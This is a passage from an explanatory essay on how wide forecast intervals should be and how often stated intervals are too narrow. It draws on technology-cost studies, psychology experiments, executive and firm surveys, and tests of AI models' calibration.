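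The ρ in the formula is the correlation between the quantities the grader averages. The figure of 1.8 applies to the average forecast error, and so to evidence of bias. Hits are less correlated than errors. If the errors are bell-shaped and correlated at 0.5, hits on 80% intervals are correlated at only about 0.16, and ten intervals count for about four. Correlation still makes very good and very bad records more likely at the same level of skill. A well-calibrated forecaster has about a 12% chance of five hits or fewer, compared with 3% if the errors were independent, and about a 24% chance of ten hits, compared with 11%.

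### Why AI forecasts miss together

The outcomes of AI questions are related because the same new models, built with the same advances in computing power and algorithms, improve results on many tests at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares models' scores on pairs of tests drawn from a set of 17, and reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 overall and 0.68 for pairs from different subject areas. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single underlying factor accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores.

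These figures describe how models compare with each other, not how forecast errors are correlated, so they can't simply replace ρ in the formula. They may also be inflated because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. But they make it implausible that the errors are independent. Someone who forecasts ten test results in January, each by extending the recent trend, will probably see most results come in above the forecasts if progress that year is faster than usual.

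*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how a common cause can also reward gambling. In September 2024, many questions about 2025 depended on who would win the US presidential election. An honest forecaster would average over both results, while a gambler could assume one winner, answer every question accordingly, and have a roughly even chance of scoring very well. Proper scores don't prevent this if the prize goes only to the top scorer, so the winner of a large contest is probably less skilled than the score suggests. The paper recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each, so that one event can't decide every result.

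Graders can also check whether misses cluster in time. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) found that intervals for interest rates often had about the right coverage but that their misses clustered. For a user, several misses in a row can be much worse than the same number spread over decades.

### Vague, annulled and forgotten questions

All these methods work only if someone can determine the outcome. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly from a cultured animal product for under $100. As the date approached, it was unclear what counted as "regularly" or as a "restaurant", and the bettors needed an arbiter. "AI company revenue" has the same problem if the forecaster doesn't specify annualized revenue or revenue earned in a calendar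 year. For a fast-growing company, one figure could be inside the interval and the other outside.

Even when a question is worded precisely, a forecaster who was right about the technology can still lose points. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) mentions a question whose technical requirements AI developers had met, but nobody had submitted the result to a journal, as the question also required.

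When nobody can determine the outcome, the organisers annul the question. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%. In the paper's own set, a human checker judged that 3 of 100 questions needed annulling, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. Annulling a few questions at random does little harm, but annulment can distort the results when it depends on the outcome. For example, if the maintainers of a test retire it because AI models have become too good at it, annulling the questions about it removes evidence of fast progress.

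Questions about dates have a similar bias, because events that happen early are the first that anyone can grade. Dillon looked at 41 Metaculus questions that asked when something would happen in AI. Forecasters had given five of the events at least a 75% chance of happening by the time Dillon checked, and only two of those five had happened. This suggests that forecasters, if anything, expected progress too soon, though one of the other three events may in fact have happened. The seven questions that had resolved seem to show the opposite, because six of them resolved earlier than forecasters expected. A question author promised to resolve up to 40 overdue AI questions but had not done so 18 months later.

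The forecasts people remember are an even more selective sample than the ones that have resolved. People tend to remember a spectacular success or failure and forget the ordinary forecasts made at the same time. If 100 well-calibrated forecasters each gave ten independent 80% intervals, by chance about 11 would get all ten right and about three would get five or fewer. Forecasters would look underconfident if we quoted only the first group, and overprecise if we quoted only the second.

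To avoid this, a grader should list every forecast and choose which version of each to score before looking at the outcomes. Dillon used the forecast in place a quarter of the way through each question's lifetime. This counted each question once and excluded forecasts made when the answer was already obvious. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) still displays annulled and resolved questions, so readers can see what dropped out of the record.

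## How fast should an interval widen with time?

The National Hurricane Center can size its forecast cone from years of recorded errors at each horizon. Most forecasters have not predicted the same AI quantity often enough to do that, but they can estimate how fast an interval should widen from how unevenly the quantity has grown so far.

### From yearly surprises to a cone

Suppose a start-up earns $10 million a year, and its revenue has tripled in an average year. On a logarithmic scale, that is a rise of about 1.1 a year (the natural logarithm of 3). The standard deviation of the yearly rise, σ, measures how much growth varies from year to year. If σ is 0.4, revenue multiplies by between 2 and 4.5 in about two years out of three.

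The simplest model of such growth is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of revenue rises by a constant average amount, the drift, plus a surprise unrelated to earlier surprises. The effect of each surprise is permanent, so after a bad year the company grows from a lower base and has no tendency to return to its old path.

If the forecaster knows the drift exactly, the error τ years ahead is the sum of τ surprises. The variances of independent surprises add up (a variance is a squared standard deviation), so the error has a variance of τσ² and a standard deviation of σ√τ. An interval for four years ahead should therefore be only twice as wide as one for next year, because good and bad years partly cancel out.

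In practice the forecaster has to estimate the drift from m past yearly changes. The average of m changes has a variance of σ²/m. The same mistake about the growth rate then enters every year of the forecast, so after τ years it is τ times as large, with a variance of τ²σ²/m. This mistake comes from past surprises and the rest of the error from future ones, so the two variances add up:

**variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)**

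The second term is small at short horizons but grows faster. The terms are equal when τ = m, that is, when the forecaster looks as far ahead as the record goes back. Far beyond that point, the interval widens almost in proportion to the horizon. With five past changes, the start-up's true average growth could easily be 2.5x or 3.6x a year instead of 3x, and over five years that error compounds to a factor of about 2.4.

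The forecaster also has to estimate σ from the same five changes, which may have varied less than usual. Student's t distribution allows for this. With m − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom, an 80% interval extends 1.53 standard deviations either way, compared with 1.28 for a normal distribution.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Factor either way, drift and σ known | Factor, drift estimated | Factor, drift and σ estimated | Resulting 80% interval |
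|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 million | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | $15 million to $59 million |
| 3 | $270 million | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.8 | $70 million to $1.0 billion |
| 5 | $2.4 billion | 3.1 | 5.1 | 7.0 | $350 million to $17 billion |

A forecaster who used only the square-root rule and a normal distribution would make their intervals too narrow. Their "80%" intervals would contain the outcome about 69% of the time after one year and 58% after five.

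### A test on 53 technologies

The formula is only useful if real quantities behave roughly like random walks. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this assumption on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, solar panels, Japanese beer and many industrial chemicals.

They used hindcasting, which means making forecasts from a past date with only the data available by then. For each technology and each possible starting year, they took the six years of costs up to that year (five annual changes) and forecast every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts with known outcomes. Transistor costs are far more erratic than milk costs, so they divided each error by the standard deviation estimated from the same five changes.

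The squared errors grew with the horizon much as τ + τ²/m predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted. So intervals computed from the formula would have been too narrow by a factor of about 1.4 on the logarithmic scale.

Farmer and Lafond's explanation is that the surprises are correlated. A year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so good and bad years cancel out less than the square-root rule implies. Part of this correlation may come from averaging prices over each year, which makes neighbouring changes correlated even when the underlying price is a pure random walk. Their corrected model carries a fraction θ of each year's surprise into the next year. With a long record and a distant horizon, this multiplies the variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), which is 1.9 with their chosen θ of 0.63.

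They chose θ = 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the size of the observed ones. Their estimates of θ from the cost records averaged only about 0.25, which predicts smaller forecast errors than those observed. The match in overall size is therefore not independent evidence for the model. The match in how errors grow with the forecast horizon is better evidence, because one value of θ had to fit all 20 horizons.

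If the corrected model is right, forecast errors divided by their predicted size should all follow the same Student's t distribution, whatever the technology or horizon. The rescaled errors did fall on nearly the same curve. No single technology has a long enough record to test its own intervals, but rescaling allows errors from technologies as different as beer and transistors to be pooled in one test. The 6,391 forecasts overlap heavily in time, so they provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent forecasts. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by simulating 10,000 artificial datasets with the same overlaps, and errors in the simulated data often deviated from the curve by at least as much as the real ones. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be slower than forecast, though the tendency was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead.

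For the start-up, the correction would leave the one-year interval at a factor of about 2 but widen the three-year interval from a factor of 3.8 to about 5.3 and the five-year interval from 7.0 to about 12. These figures are rough because the corrected formula is only approximate for a record this short, and the value of θ comes from technology costs, not revenue.

Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies were less predictable. On their fitted line, a technology whose cost falls by 0.1 a year on the logarithmic scale has a σ of about 0.1, and one whose cost falls by 0.5 has a σ of about 0.4. Extending the line to something changing as fast as the start-up's revenue gives a σ near 0.86. No technology in the dataset improved that fast, and the line was fitted to costs rather than revenue, so 0.86 isn't a usable estimate. It is still a reason to doubt a small σ estimated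 from a few years of very fast growth.

### The solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond then forecast the price of solar panels, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been falling by about 10% a year. They gave about a 5% chance that the 2030 price would be at or above the 2013 price. With their rounded parameters, the median for 2030 is about 15 cents per watt and the 80% interval runs from 4 to 56 cents. Without the correction for correlated surprises, the 5% chance would have been only about 1%.

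This forecast was based on 33 yearly changes, so most of its uncertainty came from future surprises rather than error in the estimated trend. Even so, the upper end of the 80% interval is 14 times the lower end.

Many published charts extend a straight line fitted to past data on a logarithmic scale. The usual band around such a line assumes that departures from the trend are temporary, so surprises don't accumulate and the band widens much more slowly than a random walk's. Farmer and Lafond found that random-walk forecasts were more accurate on average, especially at short horizons. The random walk starts from the latest value, whereas the fitted line can start from an outdated level.

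### Forecasting from production instead of time

Costs may fall because manufacturers gain experience, not simply because time passes. Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, and the graph of this is called an experience curve. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

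Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, worked out how wide the intervals around an experience curve should be and tested them on 51 products. The formula again has a term for future surprises and a term for the estimated trend, but the trend term now depends on how much production grows:

**variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + (future growth in experience)² / (sum of squared past yearly growth))**

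Experience here means the logarithm of cumulative production. If experience grows by the same amount every year, the formula becomes σ²(τ + τ²/m) again. This was nearly true for most of the products, because cumulative production smooths out yearly fluctuations and looks much like a steady exponential. The two laws therefore made similar forecasts and tended to miss in the same direction, and Wright's law was only slightly more accurate.

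Even that small advantage is overstated, because the Wright's law forecasts in the test used actual future production figures. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, and uncertainty about production would widen the interval. When Lafond and colleagues assumed that cumulative production of solar panels would keep growing by about 38% a year, Wright's law gave almost the same forecast as Moore's law.

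The two approaches differ more when production is about to speed up. If experience grows twice as fast as it did in the past, the trend term becomes four times as large. With five past changes and a five-year horizon, this makes the interval about 1.6 times as wide on the logarithmic scale. The same reasoning applies to anyone who forecasts AI performance from computing power and expects spending on it to accelerate. A large planned increase moves the central forecast and also increases the effect of any error in the estimated relationship between computing power and performance.

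### Experts compared with statistical models

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared intervals from models based on Wright's and Moore's laws with intervals that experts gave in structured surveys. They generated the models' forecasts from various past years and checked both sets of intervals against actual costs in 2019. The study covered six technologies, which CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists as nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, which make hydrogen from water.

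The models' 90% intervals contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Both methods produced medians above the actual cost for five of the six.

The experts' lower coverage could therefore come from intervals that were too narrow, medians that were further off, or both. Width probably played a part, since the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models when Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) also report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past technology forecasts found outcomes outside experts' ranges too often.

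The comparison covers only six related technologies, one outcome year and horizons of at most ten years, so it can't establish how much better the models are. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, makes the same point about the period and the correlated technologies in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, a research centre linked to the study.

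### When the trend itself changes

The random walk allows for good and bad years around a constant drift, but the drift can also change. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that the learning rate for onshore wind (the percentage fall in cost for each doubling of experience) averaged 35–46% over five recent years. That was two to four times the long-term rate, and most of the experts the laboratory surveyed in 2015 hadn't expected it. A statistical test in *From Sputnik to Starship* suggests that the experience curve for space launches has been steeper since 2010.

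Intervals should widen faster than the formula implies if the drift changes over time. Suppose the start-up's drift shifts each year by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each shift affects growth in every later year, so the effects accumulate, and at long horizons the added variance grows with the cube of the horizon. Future shifts alone would add 0.55 to the five-year variance of 1.6 and 3.85 to the ten-year variance of 4.8.

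Farmer and Lafond's data contain several clear breaks in trend, yet the errors didn't grow faster than their formula predicts over 20 years. This suggests that breaks are usually too small or too rare to badly miscalibrate the intervals on average, although fitting θ to the errors may have absorbed some of the breaks' effect. But intervals that are accurate on average over 53 technologies and many decades can still fail someone forecasting several related quantities at once, since those forecasts tend to miss together. Every method in Meng and colleagues' comparison underestimated progress, which CORDIS suggests was due to new energy policies and market forces.

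The break can also come from a change in the technology itself. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) warns that any mathematical description of a technology's cost is likely to fail when the technology changes substantially.

### Short records

Many AI series, including METR's task time horizons, cover only a few years. The formula works with a short record, but the intervals soon become very wide. With two past changes instead of five, and the same estimated σ, the start-up's two-year interval widens from a factor of 2.8 either way to a factor of 12.

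Collecting data more often improves the estimate of σ but not of the drift. The estimated drift is the difference between the last and first logarithms divided by the time between them, so 60 monthly changes measure it no better than five yearly ones. If the monthly surprises are independent, using monthly data lowers the start-up's five-year factor from 7.0 to about 5.2. Twenty years of data would lower it to 3.8, provided the trend stayed the same throughout. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, lengthening the record from 4 to 16 changes reduced the errors about as much as expected if the trend were constant.

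A short record also makes it hard to choose a model. *The structure of technological learning* shows that cost projections for electrolysers differ materially under different reasonable assumptions about how experience spreads between regions and designs, even with the same learning rate. An interval calculated from one model leaves out this uncertainty.

When a technology has too little data of its own, forecasters can borrow data from similar technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts how complex and customised a technology's components were, rather than what it would cost. They then matched the answers to learning rates observed elsewhere. For two kinds of solar power and onshore wind, the projected ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. This is encouraging, though the figure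 doesn't show how narrow the ranges were.

### Floors and ceilings

A random walk on a logarithmic scale can rise or fall without limit, which is unrealistic for many quantities. A score on an AI test, for example, can't exceed 100%. If a model already scores 90%, an interval of a factor of two either way would have an impossible upper end of 180%.

Costs often have a floor because one component stops getting cheaper. Fuel makes up about 40% of the total cost of coal power, according to Farmer and Lafond, and the price of coal has shown no long-term trend. If everything else became free, the total would fall only by a factor of 2.5 unless plants burned less coal. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) forecasts a floor of around $35 per megawatt-hour for wind power, because costs other than the main equipment have stayed constant over the long term. A trend fitted to the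 total cost can look steady for years while the falling component is still large, then flatten as the constant component becomes most of the total. Forecasters can see the floor earlier if they forecast the components separately.

### Technologies chosen because they improved

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, petrol, sugar and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14% a year in their data. They chose which technologies to keep using each one's whole record, including the years they later forecast. A forecaster with only six years of data couldn't have known which costs would clearly fall over the whole record.

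This is survivorship bias, and the database had it before they removed anything. Its compilers collected cost records from published work, and researchers are more likely to publish an experience curve for a product that succeeded. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their data, which come from much the same source, probably have a strong sample bias.

Farmer and Lafond checked whether their results depended on particular technologies by repeatedly removing a random half of the 53 technologies. The errors still grew with the horizon in much the same way. This check can't detect survivorship bias, because the remaining technologies had been selected in the same way as those removed.

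The bias probably makes the intervals too narrow on the side of slow progress, because technologies that improved for a few years and then stalled are more likely to be missing from the data. AI forecasters face a similar problem. People plot task time horizons and the revenue of leading AI companies partly because these have grown fast. A forecaster who estimates σ only from such successes will give too little probability to a stall.

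## Are the intervals people state usually too narrow?

Most published intervals for AI come from someone's judgement rather than a formula like Farmer and Lafond's. Psychologists have tested judgement-based intervals since the 1960s, usually on questions with known answers. Most of the intervals were too narrow, often by a lot.

### What the experiments found

*A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 1969) describes the best-known early experiments. The subjects were Harvard students who knew the basics of decision analysis. For each unknown quantity, they gave a median, two quartiles and two extreme values. Alpert and Raiffa asked for the extremes in four ways, and *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) lists how often the true value fell outside them.

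| What the students had to give | Misses if well calibrated | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 99th percentiles | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles | 0.2% | 40% |
| "Minimum possible" and "maximum possible" values | close to 0% | 47% |
| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values | not stated | 38% |

The students' 98% intervals contained the true value 54% of the time. Asking for 99.8% intervals barely helped, and nearly half of the true values lay outside the limits that the students had called the minimum and maximum possible. The students seem to have had a rough idea of a wide range and to have given it whichever interval they were asked for.

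The 50% intervals were also too narrow. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) cites Alpert and Raiffa's finding that only one-third of true values fell inside them. If the errors were bell-shaped, the 50% intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide and the 98% intervals about three times as wide, so no single correction factor would have fixed both. Alpert and Raiffa also noticed that results varied a lot between people and between questions.

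Some of that variation comes from how much people know about the topic. In a study by Pitz (1974), people divided the possible values into three parts that they considered equally likely. The middle part should have contained a third of the true values, but it contained 23% for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of well-known buildings and 47% for the ages of famous people. People were underconfident about the ages, which was the topic they knew best.

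Some of the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues review are closer to forecasting than general-knowledge questions are. Brown (1973) asked 31 people to forecast 14 quantities, such as the consumer price index, and gave them years of past data for each. Their 98% intervals missed the true value 42% of the time. For 11 of the 14 quantities, an interval from the lowest to the highest past value would have contained the true value.

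Pickhardt and Wallace (1974) had 32 graduate students run a simulated factory and forecast events one, two or three simulated days ahead. The outcome fell outside the students' extreme values 7% of the time at one day, 24% at two days and 32% at three. Well-calibrated intervals would have missed 2% of the time. The students either didn't widen their intervals for longer horizons or didn't widen them nearly enough.

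Weather forecasters have done much better. In two experiments by Murphy and Winkler, their 75% intervals for the next day's high temperature missed 27% and 21% of the time, close to the ideal 25%. But in a study by Staël von Holstein (1971), which included rainfall and forecasts up to five days ahead, 30% of outcomes fell outside the 98% intervals inferred from forecasters' answers. Experience alone doesn't seem to be enough. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* reports that experts are more accurate than novices but also give narrower intervals, so the two groups are often about equally overprecise. Prompt, unambiguous feedback reduces overconfidence. Weather forecasters get it every day, but someone forecasting AI for 2035 will wait years for it.

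Later research has mostly agreed with the early experiments. *The three faces of overconfidence* quotes a summary, based on a 2016 review by Don Moore and colleagues, that 90% intervals routinely contain the right answer less than half the time.

### Why people state narrow intervals

Low coverage doesn't prove that intervals are too narrow on average, because uneven widths also reduce coverage. Suppose a forecaster's 80% intervals have the right average width, but half are 50% too narrow and half are 50% too wide. With bell-shaped errors, the narrow ones contain the outcome 48% of the time and the wide ones 95%, so overall coverage is 71%. Soll and Klayman (2004) found that uneven widths contribute to low coverage, but that the main cause is intervals that are too narrow on average.

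Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman attributed the narrowness to anchoring. In their account, people start from a best guess and don't move far enough from it when they set the ends of the interval. An experiment by Selvidge (1975) suggests this isn't the whole explanation. If it were, people should do better when they start with the extremes, but they did worse. The true value fell outside their 98% intervals 16% of the time when they gave the extremes first, and 8% of the time when they gave the middle values first.

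Another explanation is that people think of a few similar cases and treat them as if they showed the full range. Suppose someone correctly remembers five comparable cases and gives the range from the lowest to the highest. A sixth case drawn at random from the same population will fall inside that range only two-thirds of the time, because five cases rarely include the extremes. For m cases, the chance is (m − 1)/(m + 1).

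Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster argued in the 1990s that people prefer informative answers to safe ones. If a friend asks when you will arrive, "between six and half past" is more useful than "between five and midnight", although it is more likely to be wrong. In their experiments, people often preferred a narrow range that just missed the true value to a much wider one that contained it. If so, people who state narrow intervals may know that the true value could easily fall outside them.

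These explanations don't easily account for the result in *Wide of the Mark*, where people gave distributions that were too wide for chance events with known probabilities. People may allow enough for luck but too little for the possibility that they have misunderstood the situation. Soll, Palley and colleagues discuss a similar distinction in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*. People tend to see a coin flip as one of many possible flips. They tend to see a unique event as something they could in principle know, and most AI milestones are unique events.

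### Does the question create the overprecision?

The way a researcher asks for an interval changes its width. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) describes an experiment by Soll and Klayman, who asked some people for a single 80% interval and others for two separate limits, each with 90% confidence. The two tasks are logically the same, but people who gave a single interval were more overconfident. Soll and Klayman suggested that thinking about each limit separately brings more evidence to mind.

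Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1975) found a larger difference. One group stated quantiles in the usual way, and 34% of true values fell outside their 98% intervals. Another group answered questions such as how likely it was that Canada's population exceeded 25 million, and only 5% of true values fell outside the intervals implied by their answers. Each group had at most nine people, and the second group may have inferred the plausible range from the values in the questions. But the result is encouraging for AI timelines, because forecasters often state them as probabilities that something will happen by a given year.

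*Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) found that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged how likely a given interval was to contain the answer instead of producing the interval themselves. The memory explanation predicts this because a few remembered cases seldom include the extremes, so intervals based on them are too narrow, but the share of those cases that falls inside a given range is not systematically too high or too low.

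People also have doubts about their own intervals. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes a 2005 study by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people stated 90% intervals and later estimated that such intervals would contain the answer only about half the time. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern, mentions that people who had given 90% intervals thought on average that six out of ten were correct. The essay concludes that people don't understand what a 90% interval is and are really about 60% confident in the ranges they give.

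The format of the question probably exaggerates overprecision, so a miss isn't necessarily a sign of excessive confidence. The intervals are still no safer to use, since a reader who sees "90%" will plan for one miss in ten. Some overprecision also remains when people aren't asked for intervals. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, an experiment by Albert Mannes and Don Moore, people gave a single estimate and faced different penalties for guessing too high or too low. If the penalty for guessing too high is larger, you should lower your estimate, and the more uncertain you are, the more you should lower it. People adjusted less than their actual knowledge justified, which suggests they were too sure of their estimates.

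*How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts showed a smaller gap between stated confidence and accuracy. They gave a range first and then rated their confidence in it, and the resulting 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time.

### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Business executives forecast uncertain quantities as part of their job. *Managerial Miscalibration*, by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, used 40 quarterly surveys of US finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, from June 2001 to March 2011. The executives forecast the return of the S&P 500 share index over the next year. They also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. Soll and Klayman found that people are less overconfident when asked for each limit separately,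 as they were in this survey.

Only 36% of the executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return. About 31% of the returns fell below the interval and 33% above it, so the problem was mainly that the intervals were too narrow. If the errors were normally distributed, the intervals needed to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain 80% of the returns. Past returns suggest a similar correction. The average interval was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of one-year returns from 1950 to 2011 spanned 42.2 points, about 2.9 times as much. Only 3.4% of the executives gave an interval that wide.

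The study has more than 13,300 one-year forecasts but far fewer independent outcomes. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, and one-year returns that start in successive quarters overlap by nine months. After allowing for the overlap, Ben-David and colleagues estimate that the 36% has a standard error of 7.8 points, so it is still more than five standard errors below 80%.

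Coverage depended heavily on how turbulent the market was. It reached 59% in the calm period from June 2003 to November 2006, but was 23% when the VIX, an index of the volatility investors expect, was above its median. The executives reduced the lower bounds of their intervals at such times, but not by enough.

Weak arithmetic doesn't seem to explain why executives' intervals are too narrow. In one survey, researchers asked executives how many years $1 would take to grow to $1 million if it doubled every year. About 54% answered between 19 and 21 (the answer is 20), and those who were further off didn't give noticeably narrower intervals. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) found in *The Persistence of Miscalibration* that executives who answered repeatedly widened their intervals after a miss, but the intervals remained far too narrow.

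The executives also forecast the average yearly return over the next ten years. Their intervals averaged 9.4 points wide, about three-quarters of the historical range of 12.4 points. Their one-year intervals were only about a third as wide as the historical range for one-year returns. Executives may therefore be less overprecise at long horizons, though 1950 to 2011 contains only six separate decades for comparison.

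### Firms and their own sales

Managers know much more about their own sales than about the stock market. *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025) reports a five-year survey, run with a large payments company, that asked 6,594 US firms to forecast the revenue they would receive through that company over the next three months. The researchers could check the answers against payment records, and they paid rewards, at times up to $400, for forecasts within 10% of the actual figure. Only 18% of forecasts were that close.

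From the fifth survey on, firms also listed three or five possible outcomes, from lowest to highest, with a probability for each. Actual revenue fell below the lowest outcome or above the highest 39.4% of the time. This is not the miss rate of an interval with a stated probability, because a firm that lists $90,000, $100,000 and $110,000, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, may still think revenue could be $88,000.

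The spread of the listed outcomes is better evidence, but the paper gives two inconsistent figures for it. The first is that the variance firms expected was just under half of the actual variance. The second is that the standard deviation they expected was about half of the actual one, which would make the expected variance about a quarter of the actual variance. If the distributions were bell-shaped and centred correctly, 80% intervals based on them would contain the actual outcome about 63% of the time using the first figure and 48% using the second.

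Bias accounts for some of these misses. The forecasts were too high by an average of about 16% of the midpoint between forecast and actual revenue. Firms also differed persistently in their bias. Among those that answered at least eight times, a tenth had average errors of +51% or more and another tenth had average errors of −37% or less.

Half of these firms had two employees or fewer, and the founder or chief executive usually made the forecast. Bloom and colleagues note that studies of larger firms, including one by Jose Maria Barrero (2022), found less overconfidence. This may be because larger firms are more likely to have professional sales forecasters. In a 2025 Atlanta Fed survey, 45% of firms with at least 500 employees had them, compared with 7% of firms with fewer than ten. Probably few of the firms in these surveys have grown as fast as the leading AI companies, so their miss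 rates are a poor guide to AI revenue projections.

### Intervals that cannot all be right

A forecaster's intervals can normally be graded only after the outcomes are known, but Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, found a way to show earlier that a group was overconfident. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) invited readers to answer roughly 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Readers gave the probability of an event for about half of the questions and a 90% interval for the other half.

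One question asked what percentage of contestants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) reports that the ranges people gave were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, whatever the result. A range of 0 to 100 would have been certain to contain the result.

Suppose five people answer this question with 90% intervals of 10–30, 20–50, 40–70, 60–90 and 85–99. An outcome of 25 is inside the first two intervals, but no outcome is inside more than two, so we know before the contest that the group's coverage on this question will be at most 40%. In general, coverage on a question can't exceed the largest share of intervals that contain the same value.

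The same limit applies to probabilities. If two intervals don't overlap, the chances that they contain the outcome add up to at most 100%, whatever view of AI one holds. Those chances average at most 50%, so two people who each claim 90% for such intervals can't both be right about their chances.

A single question can't settle whether intervals are too narrow, because well-calibrated people with different information sometimes disagree sharply, though they can't do so often. If at most half of a group's intervals can be right on a fraction p of questions, the group's overall coverage is at most 1 − p/2, even if all its intervals on the remaining questions are right. For calibrated 90% intervals, p therefore can't exceed 20% in the long run, whereas Carlini found overconfidence on every question.

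The argument doesn't show who is overconfident, since half of the respondents could be perfectly calibrated and the other half wrong. It also can't separate width from bias, because intervals of a sensible width would still fail to overlap if some people guessed much too low and others much too high. Overlapping intervals wouldn't show that people are well calibrated either. If everyone had answered 80 to 85, all the intervals could still be wrong.

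It also assumes that everyone is forecasting the same quantity. Carlini's question didn't name the contest, so some respondents may have had different ones in mind. Respondents also gave a single range, a format that tends to produce narrow intervals. They were volunteers from Carlini's readership, so their answers are weak evidence of how professional forecasters would have done.

### AI models as forecasters

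AI models also give intervals that are too narrow. Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions about events in the news, and let them search articles published before the outcomes. Coverage ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 1,000 questions, even Gemini's 11-point shortfall from 90% is too large to be chance. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and companies have released more models since, so current coverage may be higher.

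Three language models made some of the same mistakes as Alpert and Raiffa's students. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, the models widened their intervals at each step, but too little, and the shortfall grew with the stated probability. They did give wider intervals on questions where their estimates were further off. When the request didn't state a probability, coverage fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

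More reasoning raised some models' coverage. Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1's stayed between 76% and 78%.

Coverage was lowest for questions with large numbers as answers. Most models had coverage above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% when it was over 100,000. This pattern may not apply to forecasts of revenue or computing power, because the size of the number depends on the units. Revenue of $5 billion counts as 5 if the question asks for billions of dollars and as 5,000,000,000 if it asks for dollars.

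Some of the questions may also have been too easy. Two of the paper's three examples concern figures that were public before September 2025: the death toll of the Air India crash in June 2025, and the $300 billion a year in climate finance that countries agreed on in November 2024. If many questions were like these, the models' coverage on real forecasts is probably lower than their overall coverage.

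There is also a little evidence of underconfidence. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes cases from an audit of 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, the agent had to give the probability that more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. It calculated a turnout of 1.34 million from the primary but called the method unstable and gave a probability of only 25%, and more than 2 million people voted.

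Cases picked from a model's worst forecasts can't show how common underconfidence is, and these forecasts were probabilities for yes-or-no questions, not intervals. The New York case doesn't suggest that the agent should have trusted its calculation more. Turnout was about 1.5 times the calculated 1.34 million, so a narrow interval around that figure would have missed it. The agent was right to doubt the figure, but it expected turnout to be lower than calculated, not higher.

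## How uncertain is the measurement of AI capability today?

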